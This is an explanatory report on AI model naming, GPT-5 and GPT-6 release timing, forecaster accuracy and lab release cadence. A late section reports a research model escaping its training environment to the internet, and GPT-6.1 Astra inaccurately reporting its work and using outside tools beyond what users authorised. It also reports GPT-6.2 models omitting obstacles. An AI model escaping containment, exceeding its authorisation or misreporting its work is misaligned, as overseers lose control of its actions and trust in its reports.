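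These growth rates also show that OpenAI couldn't have kept both the rule and its release schedule. As You told Transformer, releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require ten times as much computing capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic. Every three years would require nearly five times as much each year, which is ambitious but perhaps possible. Astra came 13 months after GPT-5, so an increase of 100 times per whole number would have required capacity to grow more than 70-fold a year.

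### Two things called GPT-5

In February 2025 Altman announced that GPT-5 would be a system combining much of OpenAI's technology, including the reasoning model o3. One online commentator responded that "GPT-5" now referred both to a product that OpenAI would launch within months and to a hypothetical model pretrained at 100 times the scale of GPT-4. People had been making forecasts about the hypothetical model since 2023. The commentator said it couldn't exist yet, because the data centres able to train it were only just opening, and that it would probably appear in 2026. The commentator also suspected that OpenAI had chosen the name to create an impression of continued fast progress.

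Hardware estimates support the distinction. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Training GPT-4 took 25,000 A100s. An H100 is about three times as powerful, so using 100 times GPT-4's training compute in the same number of days would take about 800,000 H100s. Even 200,000 GPUs, his lowest estimate for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, would have been a large share of the chips that OpenAI needed to serve its users and run experiments.

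The commentator was less accurate about what the product would be. He first described it as a wrapper around GPT-4.5 and the existing reasoning models, then conceded that this was too simple after OpenAI's head of product said it would be more than a router between them. The charge of deception is also hard to support, because Altman had described the system openly, and competition and cost are enough to explain why OpenAI built it as it did. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If so, OpenAI chose not to use the name for a model that wasn't good enough for it.

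A better reply is that a version number may fairly reflect what a model can do, whatever its size. Someone who pays for ChatGPT has no reason to care how much computation went into it. In the same Tokyo talk, Altman said that much smaller reasoning models had reached scores on many benchmarks that OpenAI would once have expected only from a GPT-6. On this view, continuing to number models by pretraining alone would have been misleading.

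80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms make a given amount of compute about three times as effective each year, or about 14 times over the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI attributes a tenfold saving to reasoning. Together, these estimates would give GPT-5 roughly 140 times the "effective compute" of GPT-4, even if OpenAI had used the same amount of raw compute for both. By that measure, the improvement was large enough to justify the new version number.

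But the calculation overstates GPT-5's improvement. The two factors probably overlap, since the yearly improvement may already include some of the reasoning gain. Efficiency gains that researchers measure on small models often shrink on large ones. RL helps most where a program can check the answer. Altman told the audience in Tokyo that models trained this way do not get better at everything, whereas he associated each earlier hundredfold step with a major new ability. That is a serious limitation for a forecast about *general* intelligence, because a model can be worth 140 times GPT-4 in mathematics but much less in, say, running a business.

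Another drawback of numbering by capability is that nobody has defined how much better a model must be to deserve a whole number, whereas a ratio of compute means the same thing every time, even if outsiders have to estimate it. In its launch post, OpenAI calls Astra "a new generation of intelligence" and supports the claim mainly with test results it chose itself.

For anyone who originally meant the larger model, GPT-5's release in August 2025 didn't settle the question, because no model of that size existed. Their deadline fell at about the time of Astra's release, or later. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, an extra 13 months adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that it comes first.

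### Naming in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's decimal version numbers stopped following release order even before GPT-5. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, two months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI describes GPT-4.1 as the better performer. The reasoning models were numbered separately, and OpenAI skipped from o1 to o3 to avoid a clash with the telephone company O2. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to GPT-4o's base model. Under the 100-times rule, which counts pretraining, o1 would not have received a new number, even though it was the first model of a new kind.

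The decimal versions after GPT-5 are just as inconsistent. Goldman (2026) treats them as incremental updates in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*. But Brockman confirmed that GPT-5.5 was the model codenamed Spud, which came from a new pretraining run, and OpenAI priced it at twice as much as GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore seems to have given a whole number to GPT-5, which used less compute than the model before it, and a decimal to a substantially larger model.

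By 2026 most of the large companies had added or changed a word in their models' names, and that word is often more informative than the number.

| Company | Names in 2025 | Names in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra; also Terra and Luna | The o-series ended; tiers now share a number |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and 5.1 | New names alongside the older tiers |
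| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon | Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Muse Spark | New family, and the count started again |

Anthropic has used tiers the longest. Sonnet is a medium-sized model and Opus a large one, and the number marks the generation. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Opus 4 used three times as much training compute as Sonnet 4, although both are numbered 4. It also estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more than twice as much as Claude 3 Opus, so a newer medium-sized model can use more training compute than an older large one. In October 2024 Anthropic improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially without changing its name. Users began calling the new version "3.6", and Anthropic named the next one 3.7.

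Mythos is the clearest case of a name that marks scale. When it appeared, it was well ahead of the trend on a combined set of benchmarks, and 80,000 Hours reports that the leading explanation is a significantly larger pretraining run. The first version, Mythos Preview, had no number, so anyone watching for a jump in Anthropic's version numbers would have missed it.

OpenAI's tiers came later and work similarly. Luna and Astra are both called "GPT-6". Even the full name may not identify a single model. OpenAI explains in a footnote to its launch post that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the one it sells to developers.

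A forecast that depends on a model's name can become hard to settle if the company skips or drops that name. Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, though its smaller Flash models reached 3.8, and it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Anyone who asked in early 2026 whether AGI would come before Gemini 3.5 Pro would now be waiting for a model that Google has no plans to release. Meta dropped the Llama name for its newest models in April 2026, so a forecast of AGI "before Llama 5" has the same problem.

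Version numbers from different companies aren't comparable either. In OpenAI's own table of results, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on one broad index of ability, 65.7 to 61.2.

### Which signals an outsider can check

A model's version number can signal the scale of its training run, its level of ability, its place in a product line, or the company's desire for attention. Its place in the product line is the easiest of these to verify, because companies publish lists of which model replaces which, but it is also the least informative about AGI.

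A model's scale has to be inferred from clues such as price and speed. Price roughly follows the cost of running the model. Anthropic first charged five times as much for Mythos as for Opus 4.7, which fits the idea that Mythos is much larger. But prices are misleading for comparing models from different years. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and Astra at $10, though Astra had the larger training run. Newer chips run large models more cheaply, and RL can greatly increase the cost of training without adding parameters. Speed can also mislead. GPT-4.5 took 112 seconds to write the code for one small drawing in the *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* test, which was a good hint that it was large, but a reasoning model can be just as slow because it writes so much before answering.

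When a company doesn't disclose how it trained a model, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. On models whose compute was already known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range extended to a factor of 5. If each version number means 100 times more compute, those errors are only 0.2 and 0.35 of a version number, so the method could easily distinguish a GPT-4 from a GPT-5 in the old sense. However, it works badly for reasoning models, and Epoch AI doesn't use it on them. The estimates also can't be used to test whether more compute produces better scores, because they assume that it does.

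Ability is easier to check, because anyone with access can test a released model. Independent tests also provide information that compute figures don't. Transformer notes that Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, had more pretraining data than any other model at the time, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A forecaster who wants a milestone that will still be meaningful in three years can therefore use a test score, or the first training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, instead of a model name. You didn't expect a pretraining run of that size before 2027.

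## Why did GPT-5 take until August 2025, and did forecasters expect it?

GPT-5 took so long mainly because OpenAI seems to have built a model it planned to call GPT-5, found it disappointing, and then given the name to a different system. Forecasters mostly did not expect this. At the end of 2023, their median release date for GPT-5 was almost a year too early, while their median for GPT-6 in the autumn of 2025 was six to nine months too late.

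### The denials of 2023

Rumours that OpenAI was training GPT-5 started before GPT-4 was released. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), Morgan Stanley claimed in February 2023 that training had begun, based on Nvidia's sales of graphics cards. An early version of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development included the same claim. Altman denied it at an MIT event on 13 April, saying "We are not, and won't for some time," Gizmodo reported.

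At the same event he said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). That described GPT-5 well but not OpenAI's plans as a whole, since GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra both took much more compute than GPT-4.

On 16 May Altman told a US Senate hearing, under oath, that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. In June he said in India that the company was "nowhere close" and was still looking at the new ideas it would need. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because serving users brought in money immediately while the return on training was uncertain. *INFER forecasters* (Frick, 2023) quotes a forecaster called heim, who pointed out that chips used to train a new model can't serve paying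 ChatGPT users at the same time.

OpenAI applied for a US trademark on "GPT-5" on 18 July 2023 (USPTO, 2023). The filing didn't mean that a release was near, because an American company can apply for a name that it only intends to use. *GPT-5 Trademark* dates the first use to 7 August 2025, 751 days after the filing.

On 13 November 2023, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. A commenter on *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* noticed that this was three days before the end of the six months in which Altman had said OpenAI had no plans to train it. He didn't necessarily break his word, because a lab can spend a long time on data, design and small experiments before it starts the main training run.

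### Orion

In March 2024 the press expected GPT-5 within months. An Ars Technica headline, which Manifold displayed next to its bets, said GPT-5 might arrive that summer as a "materially better" update to ChatGPT. Altman was less definite. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that month that OpenAI would release an amazing new model in 2024, but that he didn't know what the company would call it.

This uncertainty made rumours hard to interpret. In a Reddit discussion from around mid-2024, one user said that the head of the education company Chegg had told a conference he had already used GPT-5. Another user, dogesator, replied that the executive might have tried a model that had only a codename and assumed it was GPT-5. The story is second-hand, and either explanation is possible.

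The summer passed without a GPT-5. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and wasn't reliably better on some tasks, including coding. In December The Wall Street Journal reported that Orion was the GPT-5 project. According to the Journal, OpenAI had worked on it for more than 18 months and done at least two large training runs, each with worse results than researchers had hoped for. A six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone. OpenAI was also short of good training data, so it was paying people to write new code and solve mathematics problems for the model to learn from.

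Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources. Altman later confirmed part of the story, that Orion was OpenAI's internal name for GPT-4.5. It is less certain that OpenAI had firmly decided to sell it as GPT-5, though Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Ruthenis (2025) argues in *A Bear Case* that OpenAI had meant GPT-4.5 to be a flashy new frontier model but released it late and half-embarrassed. That fits the reports, but Ruthenis was an outside commentator who had read the same news, so his opinion adds little independent evidence.

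### How the name moved to another system

In a roadmap published on 12 February 2025, Altman said OpenAI would release GPT-4.5 within weeks and GPT-5 in the months after that, as BGR's *Sam Altman says GPT-4.5 feels like AGI* (2025) reported. GPT-5 would include o3, which OpenAI would no longer release separately. Readers argued over whether GPT-5 would contain o3 itself or only use the same reasoning techniques.

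GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February. On 4 April, Altman announced that OpenAI had changed its plans and would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in a couple of weeks after all, with GPT-5 to follow "in a few months". He said that OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought, that combining everything smoothly was harder than expected, and that the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. The last two reasons are more informative because Altman was admitting to problems, while the first is also what a company would say to make a delay sound like good news. Capacity was a constraint because OpenAI planned to give GPT-5 to free users as well as paying ones.

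When GPT-5 launched on 7 August, it contained a successor to o3 rather than o3 itself. So the meaning of the name had changed several times in a little over two years:

| Date | What "GPT-5" referred to |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | The successor to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not started training |
| November 2023 | A model that OpenAI was working on, with no release date |
| During 2024 | The next flagship, which OpenAI might call something else |
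| December 2024 | Orion, according to The Wall Street Journal |
| 12 February 2025 | A planned system that would include o3; Orion was now GPT-4.5 |
| 4 April 2025 | A planned system that would follow a separate release of o3 |
| 7 August 2025 | A fast model, a new reasoning model and a router |

Forecasting questions allowed for OpenAI giving GPT-4's successor an unexpected name. For example, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* accepted any new GPT that was the successor to GPT-4, and excluded updates, "e.g., GPT-4.5". But the questions didn't cover the case where OpenAI built an intended successor and then released it as an update, so Orion didn't count under RAND's rules.

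The renaming gave AGI 161 more days to arrive before GPT-5, the time between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, that adds about 2 percentage points to the chance that it comes first.

### What forecasters expected

On Metaculus, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site combines these forecasts. The median is the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of happening. The table compares the median at different times with the release dates of GPT-4 (14 March 2023), GPT-5 (7 August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026).

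| Event | When the crowd made the forecast | Median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 announced | September 2021 | 21 August 2022 | 205 days too early |
| GPT-4 announced | Just before release | 18 March 2023 | 4 days too late |
| GPT-5 announced | End of 2023 | 25 August 2024 | 347 days too early |
| GPT-5 announced | Between December 2024 and March 2025 | 5 July 2025 | 33 days too early |
| GPT-5 announced | Just before release | 14 August 2025 | 7 days too late |
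| GPT-5 available to the public | Just before release | 12 August 2025 | 5 days too late |
| GPT-6 released | Mid-September 2025 | 6 May 2027 | 245 days too late |
| GPT-6 released | Late October 2025 | 9 March 2027 | 187 days too late |
| GPT-6 released | November 2025 | 27 May 2027 | 266 days too late |

The forecast from the end of 2023 comes from Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), a version of the question that the site paired with one about deepfakes in the news. The crowd expected a wait of 238 days, but the actual wait was 585, about two and a half times as long. The crowd had put a quarter of the probability on dates after 10 February 2025, so its forecast was wrong but not absurd.

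Metaculus also scores the crowd against a baseline forecast that treats every date in the question's range as equally likely. A positive score means the crowd beat the baseline. The crowd scored −3.1 on the version that closed in 2023, slightly worse than the baseline. H559's page lists a score of 7.0 for the main question, which ran until the release and had 1,229 forecasters.

The median on H559's question had moved to 5 July 2025 by the time about 1,000 people had forecast, in the winter of 2024–25 or shortly after. The middle half of the probability ran from 1 May to 30 September, which included the actual date. The final medians were very accurate but the least useful, because the launch was only days away by then. lbiii (2024) opened a separate Metaculus question on public availability, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?*, on 28 March 2024. It drew 113 forecasters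 and ended with almost the same forecast, with the middle half running from 3 August to 3 September 2025. OpenAI announced GPT-5 and released it to the public on the same day, so both questions had the same answer.

Forecasts for GPT-4 had followed a similar pattern. The 37 people who answered Barnett's *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (2021) expected the announcement about seven months too early. The final median forecast for Metaculus' *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (2022) was off by four days.

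Long-range forecasts were sometimes more accurate when the question was narrower. In May 2023 the crowd on INFER, a forecasting site that later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, gave GPT-5 a 4% chance of coming out that year. One of its forecasters, ctsats, said 1%, reasoning that the gaps between models had grown and that GPT-5 would be expensive to develop. The journalist Timothy Lee told Frick that it might well take two to three years. GPT-5 came out two years and two and a half months after Frick's article, so Lee's estimate was more accurate than the Metaculus median seven months later.

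Altman's denials that OpenAI was training GPT-5 perhaps should have influenced people more than they did. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a newsletter on prediction markets, noted that Manifold's odds on GPT-5 dropped when he said this, but concluded that traders didn't expect a very long break.

In September 2024, traders on Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* also expected GPT-5 too early, giving it a 43% chance of coming out before February 2025 and a 62% chance before March. That implies a median of about 11 February, almost six months too early. If OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to Orion, which it released on 27 February, the median would have been only 16 days early. The closeness of that match is presumably partly luck, but the traders may have had a good idea of when OpenAI's next big model would be ready without knowing what it would be called.

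Manifold's odds also shifted after the change of plan in April 2025. In the market *When will GPT 5 be released?*, odds that seem to date from between the February roadmap and the April announcement had May as the most likely month at 29%, with August at only 10%. Those odds imply a median release date of about 20 June. After the announcement, the median in the site's other GPT-5 markets was around 6 August. At some point in July, Manifold traders still gave a 25% chance that GPT-5 would not be out before September.

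### Why GPT-6 came sooner than expected

Forecasters underestimated the wait for GPT-5, then overestimated the wait for GPT-6. *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) opened for forecasts on 22 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out. In September 2025, the middle half of the forecast started on 11 November 2026. By late October, it ran from 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, 23 days before the start of the October range and more than two months before the start of the September one.

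These forecasts deserve much less weight than the ones for GPT-5. Only 15 people had answered by September, 16 by October and 17 by November. In that time the median moved forward by two months and then back by almost three, though no obvious event justified either change. Mostly the same few people made all of these forecasts, so the three errors are not independent.

Traders with more recent information did reasonably well. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's market *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"* gave GPT-6 a 9% chance of coming out before June, and it didn't.

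### Three ways to extrapolate

A forecaster in March 2023 had three gaps between releases to extrapolate from: 248 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 469 from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and 1,020 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At least three simple ways of extending that series give results that differ by years. The table shows the results of applying each method to GPT-5 on the day GPT-4 came out, and to GPT-6 on the day GPT-5 came out.

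| Rule | Date for GPT-5 | Error | Date for GPT-6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average all the gaps so far | October 2024 | 298 days too early | May 2027 | 262 days too late |
| Repeat the last gap | December 2025 | 143 days too late | January 2028 | 485 days too late |
| Double the last gap | October 2028 | 1,163 days too late | May 2030 | 1,362 days too late |

Doubling the previous gap was the rule that best fitted the data in early 2025, since each gap had been about twice as long as the one before. On the day of Altman's roadmap, a commenter on the forum LessWrong did this calculation and got 20 September 2028 for GPT-5, three weeks earlier than exact doubling would give. The commenter didn't believe the date, but was responding to someone who had claimed that the long wait for GPT-5 showed progress was slowing. The calculation was meant to show that GPT-5 wasn't late by the historical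 pattern. The other person replied that if the gaps kept doubling, steps between models would soon take decades, and that investment had grown so much since GPT-3 that the old gaps might not be comparable.

The early gaps grew partly because OpenAI was multiplying compute by a large factor each time, and a cluster for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars takes longer to build than one for a model that costs a few million. But ChatGPT increased the money available, and so how quickly OpenAI could build. A forecaster can't tell from three gaps which of these effects will be larger.

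In mid-2024, Dogesator assumed that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be as long as the previous one, and so predicted that GPT-5 would come out in December 2025. That was only four months too late, and much closer than the crowd's forecast from half a year earlier. Dogesator also cited Nvidia's new B200 chips, which wouldn't ship in large numbers until early 2025, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had talked about PhD-level ability in some areas in about a year and a half. However, Dogesator was predicting a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute, which is not what OpenAI released as GPT-5.

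Other people in the discussion objected that OpenAI couldn't wait 33 months with so many competitors. Dogesator answered that OpenAI would respond to competition by making GPT-5 better, not by releasing it sooner. On H559's question, Metaculus users voted a breakthrough by a rival model such as Gemini or Claude the most important factor, and marked it as making GPT-5 come later. Epoch AI's account suggests instead that competition from Anthropic hurried OpenAI. Competition may well have done both, by making Orion look too weak to be called GPT-5 and then making its replacement urgent.

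The average of the four gaps gives 23 May 2027 for GPT-6, only four days from the Metaculus median in November 2025. With so few forecasters, the match could easily be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if they were looking at the same list of dates. The average was too long because two of the gaps, the 1,020 days before GPT-4 and the 877 before GPT-5, came while OpenAI was trying to make a very large jump for the next whole number. Once it was willing to use a whole number for a smaller increase in compute, those gaps were a poor guide to the length of the next one.

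Ruthenis made a more extreme version of this mistake. He numbered models by size, so by "GPT-6" he meant a model trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, which he thought OpenAI might train by 2029 if it still had the money. Nobody had trained a model with close to that much compute when GPT-6 came out in 2026.

Forecasts based on hardware were more accurate than those based on model names. In February 2025, the online commentator who looked at data centres expected a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2026, and was roughly right about Astra. A forecaster who had tracked the construction of OpenAI's data centres would have got the year right, but would probably have expected the model to be called GPT-5.

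## How often do laboratories release frontier models, and how far ahead is what they keep inside?

OpenAI has released a new leading model about every two months since GPT-5, and Anthropic has kept a similar pace. In the few cases with known dates, a laboratory had its new model for between several weeks and about seven months before outsiders could use it. Some internal models are never released, so it is much harder to measure how far ahead of public models they are.

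### Releases since GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 392 days after GPT-5, with other models in between. The table lists its main releases from GPT-5 through GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (for programming) | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
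| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | exact day not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 78 since GPT-5.3-Codex |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The dates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's list of releases. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of which models academic papers test, dates GPT-5.5 to the day developers got access. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, gives only the month for GPT-5.4.

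OpenAI made eight releases in 467 days, or one every 58 days on average. It averaged one release every 52 days up to GPT-5.5 and one every 69 days after it, so it slowed slightly in the months when it was also holding models back for safety reasons.

Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released cheaper and more specialised models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* lists GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Including GPT-6.2 Astra, there were five launches in 75 days.

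Anthropic and Google are harder to compare because each sells several lines of models. These shorter series show the pace within some of them.

| Series | Releases | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus | 4 (May 2025), 4.1 (August), 4.5 (November), 4.6 (February 2026), 4.7 (April) | 2 to 3 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable | 5.1 (1 September 2026), 5.2 (9 November) | 69 days |
| Google, new generations | Gemini 3 (November 2025), Gemini 4 Argon (30 September 2026) | 10 to 11 months |
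| Google, within Gemini 4 | Argon, Carbon (10 November), Hydrogen (12 November), Neon (18 November) | 4 models in 49 days |

The Opus months are from *Think Fast*. The November dates are from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog post that takes its dates from the companies' own pages.

Epoch AI found that the capability lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. A company's releases are typically about that far apart, so a laboratory that skips a launch will often lose the lead.

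In an extreme case, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models within nine days in November 2026. OpenAI launched last, but its model didn't lead on every measure. Mynavi News reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

### What sets the pace

Most of the releases in the table probably reuse a pretrained model that OpenAI already had, because a new training run takes longer than the two months between releases. A run for Orion could take six months. GPT-5.5, which had a new pretraining run, arrived 260 days after GPT-5, and GPT-6 Astra followed 132 days later. Long runs don't rule out frequent releases, since a laboratory with enough chips can start one run while it is still finishing the model from the last.

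Post-training is the quicker way to make a new product. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained the two models with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra, which it had released 19 days earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol came a week after GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI must have been working on both at once. An interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected laboratories to train a large base model, keep it to themselves, and distil it into smaller, cheaper models to sell, by training those models on its output.

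**Serving capacity** limits how many models a company can offer at once. OpenAI gave it as one reason for delaying GPT-5 in April 2025. More recently, the company has been making room by retiring old models. It plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, 167 days after releasing it, and TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that retiring models from two generations back "frees up compute". TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5 will shut down for developers on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release.

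**Competitors' launches** can bring a release forward, though the best-known example is disputed. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'* says that Altman redirected teams from other projects to speed up development. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, confirmed an alert about Google but denied that it had sped up the release, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025). The 29-day interval is the shortest in the table, which favours Storyboard18's account. But a few weeks is enough time to finish and launch a model and hardly enough to create one, so both accounts could be partly right.

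Competitors can also affect the price. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its Fable model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra.

Safety testing takes longer when a company can't undo a release. In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely delayed an open model, which anyone would be able to download, though the delay lasted less than four weeks. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* quotes Altman explaining that the company could never take the model back once it was out.

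**Financial pressure** mostly encourages laboratories to release models sooner. OpenAI was spending tens of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure without making a profit, and a finished model earns nothing until customers can use it. Bloomberg (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing suited OpenAI, but there is no direct evidence that it chose the date for that reason.

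AI models now speed up some of this work. OpenAI says its researchers used Codex, its programming tool, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex models. If that shortened development, it hasn't yet shortened the intervals between releases. OpenAI may have used the time saved to test or improve each model.

### The holds of 2026

OpenAI's delays in 2026 affected both the development and release of its models. The company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August and stopped some RL for two weeks. It also paused some internal work on Astra to add safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. Altman said on launch day that releasing Astra had taken longer than OpenAI had hoped.

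A broader pause began on 20 September, after a research model got out of its closed training environment and reached the internet. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it paused frontier training that day and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it fixed the weaknesses they found.

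On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. This was unusual because it had already planned to launch the model in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help.

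Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done, and at staying within what they had authorised. It sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain on the "trade-off" between staying within limits and not giving up lazily at an obstacle. OpenAI wanted both, but GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the second at the expense of the first.

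Some reports said OpenAI had "shelved" GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing The New York Times, called it a cancellation. The difference matters to forecasters because a company can still release a shelved model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, 47 days after it resumed RL. That seems too short a time to pretrain a new model of Astra's size and then do RL and testing, so OpenAI probably built GPT-6.2 Astra on a model it had already pretrained. It hasn't said whether GPT-6.1 Astra used the same base model.

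According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that in two tests the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that make such omissions less frequent.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI's next top model by 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October Astra would have launched. OpenAI still used the number 6.1, releasing GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the announcement. A bet on "GPT-6.1" could therefore have paid out even though OpenAI had cancelled the strongest model of that name.

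### How long a model stays inside

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that a laboratory first uses a new model internally for weeks or months while testing and improving it. A model's release lag is the time from when it first exists inside the laboratory to when it becomes available outside. Outsiders usually know only that a model existed by a certain date, so most of the figures below are minimums.

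| Model | Evidence that it existed | First outside access | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI had trained it by August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff had it at least six weeks before the announcement | April 2026, selected organisations only | at least 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI described its hacking ability on 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | at least 27 days |
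| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had tested it by 28 September 2026 | none | still open |
| Model behind the mathematics manuscripts | It had written them by October 2026 | none when OpenAI published them | unknown |

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) puts the gap before GPT-4's release at six months, slightly less than the figure in the table. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before that release. The same legal study suggests that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5, but it gives no durations.

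The recent lags of one or two months are minimums, but the seven-month figure for GPT-4 is not, so comparing them doesn't show that the lag has fallen. The release cadence is better evidence that it has. If OpenAI had held every model for seven months while releasing one every 58 days, it would always have had three or four finished successors waiting. Holding them back would have put it at a disadvantage, because rivals were taking the lead every few weeks.

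In October 2025, Altman similarly said that OpenAI was testing prototypes and components but had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. He had reason to say so whether or not it was true, and "significantly" is vague. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within about six weeks, so it must have had at least an early version of something better at the time.

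If progress is steady, a lag can be converted into a rough lead in ability. *Frontier Lag* reports that the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year from March 2023 to April 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. At that rate, a six-week lag would be worth about 1.4 points and a seven-month lag about 7. Six weeks is 5% of the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and seven months is about a quarter of it.

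The median academic paper in the same audit tested models about 10 points, or nearly ten months of progress, behind the public frontier. So a reader who learns about AI from academic papers may be further behind the released models than those models are behind the laboratories' internal ones.

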